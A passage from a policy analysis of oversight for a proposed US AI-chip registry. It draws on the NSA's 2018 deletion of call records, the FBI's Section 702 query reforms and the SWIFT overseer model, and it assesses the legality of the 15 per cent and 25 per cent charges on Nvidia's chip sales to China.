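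Judges could strike down retention rules, but several governments kept collecting data for years afterwards or wrote new rules with the same flaw. The judgments also rest on people's rights to privacy and data protection. A data-centre company would have a weaker claim, because four weeks of records about a server rack don't reveal anyone's visits to a doctor. A maximum retention period written into the statute would protect the company better than a general right that it had to enforce in court.

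The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, provides a rare example of deletion on a very large scale. Congress changed the law in June 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' call records in bulk. From then on, PBS reported, the phone companies kept the records. The NSA could request those for a suspect's number, and then those for the numbers that had been in contact with it.

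In early 2018, NSA analysts noticed that some of the data from phone companies was faulty. If a company sent a wrong number in reply to the first request, the NSA used it in the next one and received the records of people it had no authority to investigate. By then it could not separate these from the lawful records. On 28 June, the NSA announced that on 23 May it had begun deleting all the call records it had obtained under the law since 2015 (NSA, 2018). Firstpost put the total at more than 685 million. Hourly checks on the Johor site would produce about that many records in nine months.

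The episode is fairly good evidence that a powerful agency will sometimes delete data it should not have. The NSA deleted lawful records along with the others, and it notified the congressional oversight committees and the Justice Department, which told the surveillance court. But EFF saw a pattern of blaming technical problems for breaches of the law. Outsiders also could not verify from the NSA's statement that every copy had been deleted. The NSA kept intelligence reports based on the records after conducting its own review.

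The NSA said it had fixed the cause, but it received unauthorised records again in October 2018 and shut the programme down in early 2019. Leaving the data with the phone companies had not kept the government's own file small. In 2017 the NSA obtained about 534 million records under orders covering 40 targets, because each query could bring in so many phone numbers. A chip registry could also receive unauthorised records if Nvidia or an operator sent BIS data on the wrong customers. BIS could remove those records much more easily if every record were labelled to show who had supplied it, in answer to which request and under what legal authority.

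## Courts, legislatures and inspectors as checks on access

Until the deletion date arrives, somebody has to decide who may look at the data. Suppose an analyst at an American intelligence agency wants the tenant list of the hypothetical Johor data centre, which BIS holds with the licence application. A system for controlling access has to settle six things:

1. Who may ask. It could be anyone with a login, or only trained staff.
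2. What reason they must give. "National security" fits almost any request, whereas a sentence linking one tenant to one missing shipment fits very few.
3. Who approves the request. It might be the analyst's boss, a lawyer, an official from another body or a judge.
4. What the system logs. A useful log has at least the user's name, the search terms, the reason and the time.
5. Who audits the log.
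6. What follows an improper search, both for the official and for the company.

The June text of the Chip Security Act settles none of these for the registry.

Approvers and auditors catch different problems. An approver can stop a search before anyone reads the file, but sees one request at a time and mostly has to trust the person making it. An auditor can compare hundreds of requests and notice that one official keeps looking up companies involved in a tariff dispute, but only after the official has read the files.

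### The gap in court review

People who think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. A judge can set aside a decision that is unlawful or that the agency has not properly justified. Section 1762 of ECRA, which the June text applies to the chip registry, blocks such suits. It turns off the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with an exception for civil penalties.

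A few claims survive, though none is strong for a Malaysian company:

- It could argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution, because courts usually hear such claims unless Congress has clearly barred them. But the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, does not protect a foreigner's property abroad. In 2020 it held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. An American parent or tenant would have rights of its own, but weak ones over records that a company has already handed over.
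- A company in the United States, such as Nvidia, could refuse a subpoena. BIS would then need a court order, and the court would have to hold a hearing first. The Johor owner could not count on Nvidia to do this on its behalf.
- If BIS tried to fine the owner, it could defend itself at a hearing, where it might learn how BIS had used its data.
- The exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so the owner could ask for its own file and sue if BIS refused. The file would not necessarily show who had read it.

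A company's remaining option is to argue that BIS acted entirely outside its powers. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, tried this after BIS put it on an export blacklist in 2020 over alleged forced labour, arguing that ECRA did not allow blacklisting on human rights grounds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington considered the claim despite section 1762, but required Esquel to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition, which it could not do. The Supreme Court has since described claims of this type as a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt.

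The Johor owner would lose for the same reason, because the June text does not prohibit any particular use of registry data. If Congress added a use limit, the owner could at least cite it.

Secrecy makes all of these claims harder. An October 2020 rule lets BIS give a reviewing court classified information that the judge reads in private and the company's lawyers never see (Visual Compliance 2020). A company that doesn't know about a search may never reach court. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702, a surveillance law, because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Section 702 also offers the best evidence of how access rules work in practice.

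### Section 702 and its search rules

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), enacted in 2008, lets American agencies gather foreign intelligence by requiring US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026). The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with those targets. The FBI receives data on about 3 per cent of targets, and its staff may search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address.

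Section 702 closely resembles a chip registry in that the government collects data from companies for one purpose and officials then want to use it for others. But Section 702 has its own court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which consists of 11 federal judges. Every year the court reviews the government's rules for collecting, keeping and searching the data, though it does not approve each target or search. The government must report every violation it discovers, and the court can then limit or end the government's authority to collect.

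*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, sets out the three-part test that each FBI search must meet. The user must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must frame the search so that it does not bring up much else. The test also applies to searches about foreigners, but most of the related safeguards cover only "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States.

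| | FBI search for an American | FBI search for a foreigner | Chip registry, June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Staff with yearly training | Staff with yearly training | Not specified |
| Reason | Specific facts, in writing | Specific facts, usually unwritten | Not specified |
| Approval | FBI lawyer, or the deputy director for politicians and journalists | Usually none | None |
| Audit | Every search | Samples | None |
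| After a breach | Report to the court and Congress, possible loss of access | Report to the court and Congress, possible loss of access | Not specified |

A Malaysian data-centre company would be in the middle column. An American law that copied Section 702's protections for Americans could therefore leave most companies in the chip registry protected by little more than a sample audit.

### The improper searches and the yearly counts

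From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of improper FBI searches. Many came from batch jobs, in which a user runs a long list of names with a single justification. In 2018 the court ruled that the way the FBI applied its search rules violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

The FBI responded in 2019 by making users give a reason before they could read what a search for an American had found. But the software let them choose a reason from a menu, and the violations continued. FBI staff searched for the names of people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of involvement in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court doubted that picking from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. In April 2022 it described the FBI's problems as "persistent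 and widespread", as quoted in *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023) by CDT, a digital rights group. CDT estimated that the FBI ran over 8,000 improper searches in 2022.

The number of searches for Americans then fell dramatically. The FBI's reporting years run from December to November.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
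| 2022 | About 200,000 | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

Part of the fall comes from a change in counting. The FBI used to count every search, but now counts a phone number once a year however often its staff look it up. That change alone cut the 2022 figure by about 40 per cent. The official fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from 119,383, which gives a fall of 94 per cent by 2025. The 2021 total is also a poor starting point because about 1.9 million of its searches concerned possible victims of foreign hackers, and FBI systems count every search in a batch as a search for an American if any one of them is.

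The FBI also left some searches out of its count. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the programme, describes a filter in FBI software that listed everyone who had been in contact with a foreign target. Users could pick an American from the list and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not count it, and users probably did not get approval or record a reason. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024, but the FBI did not switch it off until early 2025. The true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is unknown.

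### What reduced the misuse

The share of improper searches is a better measure than the total, because it shows how often staff broke the rules. In the samples that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, about 9.4 per cent of searches failed the three-part test in 2021 and 3.1 per cent in 2022. In the year from 20 April 2024, the department checked every search that the FBI had labelled as a search for an American. Of these 9,089 searches, 68 (0.7 per cent) failed the test and another 59 broke procedural rules. These figures do not cover the filter, and the inspector general relied on the department's legal judgments instead of checking individual searches. Even so, the fall from 9.4 per cent to under 1 per cent is good evidence that compliance improved.

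Much of the drop in FBI searches of Section 702 data came before Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act on 20 April 2024. Until summer 2021, FBI software included this data in a search unless the user opted out, and many staff searched it without realising. The FBI then reversed the default, so users had to opt in. The change prevented most accidental violations, and the court could find no other explanation for the steep drop in searches that followed.

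Requiring approval for batch jobs also seems to have worked. Batch jobs led to tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring a lawyer to approve every batch, and after that reviewers found only two batches that failed the test. By then the FBI had also replaced the menu of reasons with a blank box. Users had to fill in the box before searching, because some had found ways to read the results without giving a reason.

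The 2024 act turned many of these practices into law. It also required a lawyer or supervisor to approve every search for an American and the Justice Department to audit all of those searches, and it banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought several reforms had helped but did not try to separate their effects, because the FBI had introduced so many at about the same time.

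The 68 failures show why approval can't replace audit. In 37, the user made a typing error, and in 13 the user left out a filter or ran a broader search than the lawyer had approved. No approver could have prevented those 50. In the other 18, there were too few facts to justify the search, a mistake an approver is supposed to catch.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge an approver inside the agency. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists, among others. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had turned down several, but the FBI keeps no record of refusals and could not provide examples. The 2024 act bars political appointees from approving these searches. The FBI classed Abbate's successor, Dan Bongino, as a career official although he had not been a career FBI employee, so the ban did not apply to him.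 "Sensitive" searches, a category that also covers searches for religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The rise is not evidence of misuse, but a log of refusals would make it easier to interpret.

Strict checks can discourage proper searches. Several FBI employees worried that colleagues were avoiding such searches because of the paperwork and the fear of discipline, which some called "FISA jail". The fear seems out of proportion to the penalties. Of more than 800 cases the FBI decided between June 2023 and November 2024, it found negligence in six. It suspended those six employees' access and sent them for more training, and it referred one other employee for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct.

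The largest disagreement is over whether a judge should approve searches for Americans. In 2024 the House came within one vote of requiring a court order. Just Security argues from the FBI's figures that this is now practical, because a judge would need to act only if the American had been in contact with a target, which would remove 62 to 98 per cent of the applications. For the 7,413 searches in 2025, that would have left about 150 to 2,800 applications. Courts could probably manage that number, though urgent cases would need an exception. But the proposal covers only Americans, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out, so it would not help a company in Malaysia.

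### An expiry date that did not stop the searches

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that it would have to review the programme every few years. One such review produced the 2024 reforms. The next deadline was in April 2026. Republican leaders in the House failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal, so Congress extended the law to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). The House then voted 261 to 111 to extend it again, to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Congress missed that deadline, the first it had missed in nearly two decades (States Newsroom, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, 2026).

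Collection continued anyway, because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March and the law lets the government use that approval until it runs out. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* made this point before the deadline, to counter warnings that the programme would "go dark". The court approves the search rules along with the collection, so those presumably still apply. But Congress had given a main safeguard, the Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American, an earlier end date than the collection it was meant to check. That duty was due to end by 20 April 2026.

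Supporters want to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill, which may also carry the Chip Security Act. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) presents this as a way to act before a new Democratic majority takes over and probably reforms the programme. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the Section 702 measure.

A chip law with an expiry date would need to specify what happens to the registry. If only the power to collect data expired, BIS could keep searching the data it already held. The law should end access on the day that power expires, except for open cases, and keep the audit duty in force for as long as anyone can search the data.

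### Overseers who can stop a search

An agreement between the EU and the United States lets an outsider monitor the US Treasury's searches of European bank-transfer messages. SWIFT, a company based in Belgium, carries the messages that banks send each other about international transfers. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury began demanding copies from SWIFT's American data centre to trace terrorist money, and the press revealed this in 2006. SWIFT later moved its European messages out of the United States, so the Treasury needed Europe's consent. The European Parliament rejected a first deal in February 2010, and a revised agreement took effect that August.

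Under the EU-US agreement on SWIFT data, Europol, the EU's police agency, must confirm that each US Treasury request is as narrow as possible before SWIFT hands over any data. Treasury analysts may then search the data only for terrorism and its financing. For each search, the analyst must have existing information that links the person to terrorism and must log that link. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can review searches as they happen, ask for more justification and block a search that appears to break the rules.

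Europol's data protection supervisors inspected its checks on the Treasury's requests in November 2010. They reported in March 2011 that the written requests were too vague for anyone to judge whether they met the agreement's conditions, yet Europol had approved all of them. Treasury officials had supplied further details orally, on condition that Europol's staff took no notes, so the inspectors could not find out what had persuaded the staff. Later requests had more detail but still covered very large amounts of data. Europol also has a reason to approve requests because it receives leads from the programme.

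The overseers have a better record. Joint reviews by European and American officials found that the overseers questioned some searches and blocked a small number, usually because the terms were too broad. These reviews come from the two governments that run the programme, so they are weaker evidence than an outside audit. Still, the power to block a single search seems more useful than the power to reject a whole transfer, because an overseer can stop a doubtful search without risking delays to every terrorism case that depends on the transfer.

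### What Congress and the inspectors can see

Section 1761(h) lets committee leaders demand licence files, which is valuable for oversight because the minority party can use this right when the majority would prefer not to ask. The clause also does not permit withholding information from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, whose staff may pass confidential material only to Congress.

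These powers are most useful for checking BIS's licensing decisions. A committee would need an access log to find out who has been reading the files, and no law requires BIS to keep one for the registry. Even if BIS kept a log, the committee might not be able to demand it, because its right to demand files covers information that the government *obtained* under export control law, which arguably does not include a log that BIS created itself. Congress could avoid that argument by naming the log in the Act.

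The reports that the U.S. House of Representatives put into the June text have the same gap. The Secretary of Commerce must report to Congress within 210 days on possible chip security mechanisms, and later on improvements to them. None of these reports has to include how many times officials searched the registry or which agencies received data from it. The reports would go to the Senate's banking committee and the House committees on foreign affairs and on energy and commerce, but not to the intelligence committees, which are better placed to ask what spy agencies did with the data.

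A yearly count helps only if somebody checks what it includes. Congress exempted the FBI from reporting its searches until 2024, though the government began publishing the figures in 2022. Even then, the published totals left out searches made with the filter, which Justice Department lawyers found. Congress also gave its own members more protection than most people. The FBI must generally tell a member if it searches for their name, but it has no such duty to the campaign donors or the protesters.

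Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments, with a legal right to see their department's records. The Commerce Department's inspector general could audit the registry without waiting for a complaint. But the president can remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, though she did not reinstate them.

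In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. That left Beth Williams as the only member of the five-seat board, which needs three members to act. In 2023 the three he removed had recommended that a court approve searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The other two members at the time, including Williams, had objected.

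The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still issued its report on Section 702 in April 2026, but as a staff report, without a vote by a quorum of its members. The report's favourable view of the 2024 reforms matches that of the Justice Department's inspector general, so there is no need to dismiss it. But Congress received it shortly before a vote on the same programme, and the board no longer had the majority that had wanted judges involved.

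The national security unit of the FBI's own audit office had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts during the period that the inspector general reviewed. The FBI then abolished the job of the assistant director who led the office. A chip law that creates an auditor should therefore also give it a budget and a minimum number of staff.

### Remedies

Criminal penalties work best when the law makes unauthorized viewing itself a crime. In the 1990s an Internal Revenue Service employee in Boston looked up tax files out of curiosity, including a political opponent's. An appeals court overturned his fraud convictions in 1997 because prosecutors had not shown that he did anything with the information. Congress responded within months by making unauthorized inspection of tax records a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Section 1905 of title 18, the law on business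 secrets, covers only disclosure, so an official who improperly read the Johor tenant list and told nobody would probably not have broken it.

A court can exclude improperly obtained evidence so that prosecutors can't use it, but the experience with Section 702 is discouraging. Agron Hasbajrami, who was charged with trying to support terrorists, challenged the government's searches of his communications. In 2019 an appeals court held that searching the data raises Fourth Amendment questions separate from those raised by collecting it. The trial judge later found that the searches in his case had been unconstitutional, but she allowed the evidence because the agents had relied on the law in good faith.

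Excluding chip data from evidence would matter mainly to defendants in American criminal cases. Judges rarely exclude evidence merely because officials broke a statute, so Congress would have to provide for exclusion by law. Exclusion would not deter an intelligence agency choosing hacking targets or a negotiator preparing for trade talks, because neither plans to present the data in court.

A private suit for money would reach more of these cases. Tax law lets people claim at least $1,000 for each improper inspection or disclosure of their records, without proving any loss. If each of the roughly 42,695 disclosures to immigration authorities led to a successful claim, the government would owe at least $42.7 million. It can escape liability if it misread the law in good faith, so the real figure could be far lower. A similar fixed sum would help the Johor owner, which could hardly prove how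 much it lost when a spy agency read its tenant list. But the Supreme Court held in 1979 that companies cannot sue under Section 1905.

All of these remedies depend on the company finding out. A 2022 executive order created a complaints system for people in approved countries who think American intelligence agencies have mishandled their data, and they do not have to prove that it happened. According to ODNI, the system can order binding remedies. It was built largely for Europeans and covers individuals and intercepted communications, so a Malaysian company asking about registry data would be ineligible. Congress could still create a similar system for chips.

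### A procedure for the Johor file

A workable procedure would be light for the searches that catch smugglers and strict for those that reveal customers:

1. Asking: only trained officials whom their agency has named to BIS may search. They work in one system at the Commerce Department and can't download the whole registry. A "search" includes filtering, sorting and browsing.
2. Reason: the official writes down the company or chip concerned, the suspected diversion and the facts behind the suspicion. The system offers no menu.
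3. Approval: a BIS investigator checking a chip that has failed a location check needs none. A tenant list, or any request from outside BIS, needs approval from a Commerce lawyer who does not work in enforcement. An independent overseer sees the request at the same time and can block it. A request that covers more than ten companies goes to a judge.
4. Log: the system records every request, including those that the lawyer, the overseer or the judge refused. BIS keeps the log for longer than the data.
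5. Audit: the Commerce Department's inspector general reviews every tenant search within 180 days and a sample of the rest. The department publishes the number of searches, the number of different companies and the number of refusals, by agency.
6. Breach: BIS suspends the user's access the same day and has every copy deleted. It tells the company within 180 days unless a judge allows a delay. The company can claim a fixed sum wherever it is based, and deliberate misuse is a crime.

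If lives are at risk, an official could search first and submit the reason within 48 hours. The Act would also have to exempt disputes about access from section 1762, which would otherwise bar courts from hearing most of them.

The American intelligence analyst who wants the Johor tenant list would fail at the second step, since nobody suspects a diversion. If the analyst invented a suspicion, the lawyer could compare it with BIS's data on which chips have failed their checks. A false reason would therefore be easier to catch than under Section 702, where the facts often come from the FBI's own investigation. The trade negotiator who asks for Malaysia's total would need to search far more than ten companies, and a judge would see that the request involves no diversion. The Malaysian tax authority would have no named officials and could not ask at all unless the two governments agreed otherwise.

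The procedure is weak once data lawfully reaches another agency. If BIS sends one start-up's records to an intelligence agency to trace smuggled chips, that agency's own system controls who reads them next. The overseer would also need the right to inspect that system, and intelligence agencies would resist.

Malaysia might reasonably ask to choose one of the overseers. The EU won that right after its Parliament had rejected one deal, and while the bank messages were on servers outside the United States. Malaysia would have some of the same leverage if the raw location checks stayed on a server in the country. It would have much less leverage over the tenant list, because the Johor owner has to send the list to Washington to get its chips.

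## Legal limits on reusing licensing and control powers

The American government can pressure the owner of the Johor data centre without reading its tenant list. Suppose the Malaysian company has applied for another 100,000 chips while American negotiators are asking Malaysia to cut a tariff. If BIS delays the application until Malaysia agrees, it has used a security power for a trade purpose without transferring any data. Limits on the use, disclosure and retention of records don't prevent that.

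Legislators have six main tools that might limit the reuse of licensing and control powers. A statute can state a power's purpose, ban particular uses, require an official to make a finding before using it, require notice to the legislature, set an expiry date, or make a separate body authorise each use. ECRA has some version of each except the expiry date, and the licensing of AI chips for China has tested several of them since 2025.

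### The limits already in ECRA

Under ECRA's statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811), the government should use export controls only for two purposes: to withhold goods that would harm American security by adding significantly to another country's military potential, and to significantly further American foreign policy. It should use them only as far as necessary for those purposes, and only after considering the effect on the economy. Section 4815 requires the Secretary of Commerce to run the licensing system to carry out that policy.

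Section 4815 also provides that no fee "may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The sentence doesn't name the officials it binds, so it plausibly covers the president and the customs service as well as BIS.

ECRA's other limits are weaker. BIS must refuse a licence if the export would significantly harm the industries that supply the American military, but the section requires no other finding before BIS approves or refuses one. Another part of title 50 requires the president to give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the export regulations, with reasons, but a decision on a single licence isn't such a change. The departments of Defense, State and Energy also have a role in export controls, but their heads answer to the president, so they offer little protection when the president wants the new use.

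Congress has set expiry dates elsewhere in this field. For example, a U.S. Code provision on foreign-made products of American technology expires after seven years, and any waiver of its requirements must come with a report to Congress explaining why.

### The 15 per cent agreement

In 2025 the Trump administration used a security control in trade bargaining with China, without any change in statute. That April it extended its licence requirements to Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, two chips the companies had been selling to China, and then issued no licences for them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the government had held the H20 back and had told the Chinese "in the magnets deal" that sales would resume. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Fifteen House Democrats quoted Lutnick's remark in a letter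 to the president published that September (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

In August the government agreed to license both chips in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from selling them in China. President Trump said he had told Nvidia, "I want you to pay us as a country something". The government had not published a rule for the deal, and the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details, Fortune (2025) reported.

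Nvidia may never have paid the 15 per cent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees on 1 December 2026 that the company had never paid the government a fee or share of revenue before the later H200 arrangement, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

### The 25 per cent duty

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. Huang testified that Trump had first asked for 50 per cent and that he himself had suggested 15, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

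This time the government gave the charge a legal form. It used two measures, both of which took effect on 15 January 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency stopped presuming that it would refuse such licences and began to consider them case by case. The second measure was a proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which rests on Section 232, the law on imports that threaten national security. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, explain how the two fit together:

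1. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip. Nvidia can't realistically ship it straight to China, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse exports from abroad.
2. Nvidia brings the chip to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests the shipment or a representative part of it.
3. Customs charges 25 per cent of the chip's value on entry. Chips that will stay in American data centres are exempt, as are those for several other domestic uses.
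4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its licence. It can't reclaim the duty, as Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* notes.

The duty on a chip with an assumed customs value of $25,000 is $6,250. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, and the duty on all of them would total about $3.6 billion at that value.

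The real sum must be far smaller. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China has its own import licences for the H200 and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported that month. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December.

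### The defence and the objections

Kessler defended the January rule in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, arguing that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule contains real safeguards. Applicants must certify that the chips are not for military users and that the buyer screens its own customers. For each chip model, the computing power they send to China and Macau may not exceed half of what they have shipped to American customers. A licence on those terms could serve ECRA's purposes even without any payment.

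The payment is harder to defend. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the president as saying the policy would "benefit American taxpayers", but raising revenue is not among the purposes in section 4811. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that such deals tempt agencies to issue licences that undermine security "because they want the cash". That temptation is a good reason for a fee ban, whether or not one supports selling H200s to China.

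Vivian Dong, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, makes the fullest case against both charges in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). Dong first argues that they break the fee ban. The argument is very strong against the 15 per cent agreement, because the president described the payment as the price of the licences. It is weaker against the 25 per cent duty, because Customs collects that on an import and the government can say that BIS charges nothing for considering the application. Dong replies that the government has only changed where it collects the money. Huang himself told the committees that the charge was a licensing fee for inspecting the technology. His description doesn't help the government, but a court wouldn't treat it as decisive.

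The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on export cargo that Congress had called a user fee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*. The Cato Institute considers the constitutional objection weaker for H20s because they go to China from Taiwan and so arguably never leave any American state. H200s, however, now pass through US customs and leave from American soil. This route gives the government an answer to the fee ban, but it can no longer use its best answer to the export clause, which is that the chips never leave a state.

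Clark Packard of Cato told Reason (2025) that the government might have another defense, since the clause limits Congress and the president imposed the charge. This defense is weak because the president has no peacetime power to tax except what Congress grants, and Congress can't grant a power that the Constitution denies it.

Dong's remaining argument concerns Section 232, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The proclamation is based on American dependence on foreign chips, yet it exempts nearly every chip that Americans will use. In practice, the duty falls on chips that enter the United States only because BIS requires them to do so before they go to China. The duty therefore looks much more like a charge on exports than a measure against imports.

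### Who could sue

Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff but is unlikely to sue. It agreed to pay, it depends on BIS for its other licences, and Huang called access to the Chinese market "a big gift". Its shareholders could sue over the lost revenue, but they may prefer most of the sales revenue to none. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) made this point about the 15 per cent deal.

Dong proposes many other possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies with Chinese customers, AI developers that compete with Chinese ones, and American buyers who might wait longer for their chips. A plaintiff in a federal court must show an actual or imminent injury that the government's action caused and that the court can remedy. The licences, rather than the payment, would hurt these companies, so Dong relies on Trump's remarks to argue that the government would not have granted the licences without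 the payment.

States that tax Nvidia have a different argument. Each taxes a share of the company's profit, which the charge reduces. If Nvidia paid $1 billion and California taxed a tenth of its income at 8.84 per cent, the state would lose $8.84 million. But a state is worse off overall only if Nvidia would have made the sales without the payment. The rival companies have to prove the opposite, that the licences depended on the payment. Both kinds of plaintiff might still get into court, since judges don't always subtract a scheme's benefits from its harms.

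A court would also have to find that section 1762, which rules out ordinary suits over export controls, doesn't bar the case. Changji Esquel, a textile company that challenged its blacklisting, failed because it couldn't identify a specific prohibition that BIS had violated. The fee ban is such a prohibition, and Dong thinks it meets the test.

Dong's January article ended with a call for somebody to sue. Neither Cameron nor BigGo Finance mentions a lawsuit in covering Huang's testimony eleven months later, which is weak evidence that nobody has sued. A case has since become harder to bring, because so few H200s are reaching China that a competitor would struggle to show it had lost a sale to them.

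### The tariff ruling

Importers were much more successful in challenging the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025 on goods from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs.

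The majority relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words. IEEPA's long list of powers doesn't mention tariffs or duties. A power to regulate doesn't normally include a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate share trading but can't tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, so the government's reading would mean that Congress had authorised export taxes, which the Constitution forbids. Three of the six justices added that Congress must speak clearly before a court will find that it has delegated a power this large.

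ECRA's catch-all power to take "any other action necessary" does not look like a power to raise revenue either, so the ruling helps anyone challenging a share like the 15 per cent. It helps less against the H200 duty, because Section 232 expressly mentions duties and the court noted that it had upheld import licence fees under that law in 1976.

| | 15 per cent share | 25 per cent duty | Emergency tariffs |
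|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Agreement in return for licences | Import duty under Section 232 | Import duties under IEEPA |
| Who bears it | Nvidia and AMD, who agreed to it | Companies that want to sell to China | Importers, who got nothing in return |
| Strongest objection | ECRA's fee ban | Constitutional ban on export taxes | IEEPA gives no power to tax |
| Where to sue | An ordinary federal court | Probably the Court of International Trade | Court of International Trade |
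| What a win might bring | Licences without the share, or no licences | A refund, or no licences | An end to the tariffs, perhaps refunds |

The tariff plaintiffs included small businesses that owed more money on every shipment. They had no deal with the government that winning could put at risk, and a court could help them by stopping the collection. If a company defeats the chip charge, the government might withdraw the licences too, which would help Huawei and hurt Nvidia.

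The choice of court also mattered. The two small companies that gave the case its name were right about the law, but the justices ordered their case dismissed because only the Court of International Trade can hear tariff disputes. The justices ruled for the importers in a companion case that had started in that court.

The remedy was still incomplete. The ruling gave no guidance on refunding the more than $200 billion that customs had collected, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. Within hours, the administration replaced the tariffs by invoking Section 122 of a 1974 trade law (Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*). Section 122 caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days, whereas the power the president had used before had no stated limits.

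### Old words and new purposes

The tariff ruling stops presidents from using IEEPA to impose tariffs, but it does not restrict the aims for which they may use the powers that IEEPA does list. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* describes a hypothetical future president who bans imports of petrol cars by linking fossil fuels to foreign adversaries, and argues that a ruling for the government would have left "no serious legal obstacle" to this. The actual ruling does little to prevent such a ban, because IEEPA expressly lets the president "prohibit" imports.

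ECRA has the same weakness. A deal with China over magnets is clearly foreign policy, and arguably national security too, since American weapons need magnets. Nobody paid a fee in that deal, so the fee ban didn't apply. A court reviewing the deal would probably have to find that the government had used its licensing power for a proper purpose, even though the H20 was no less useful to the Chinese military after the deal than before it.

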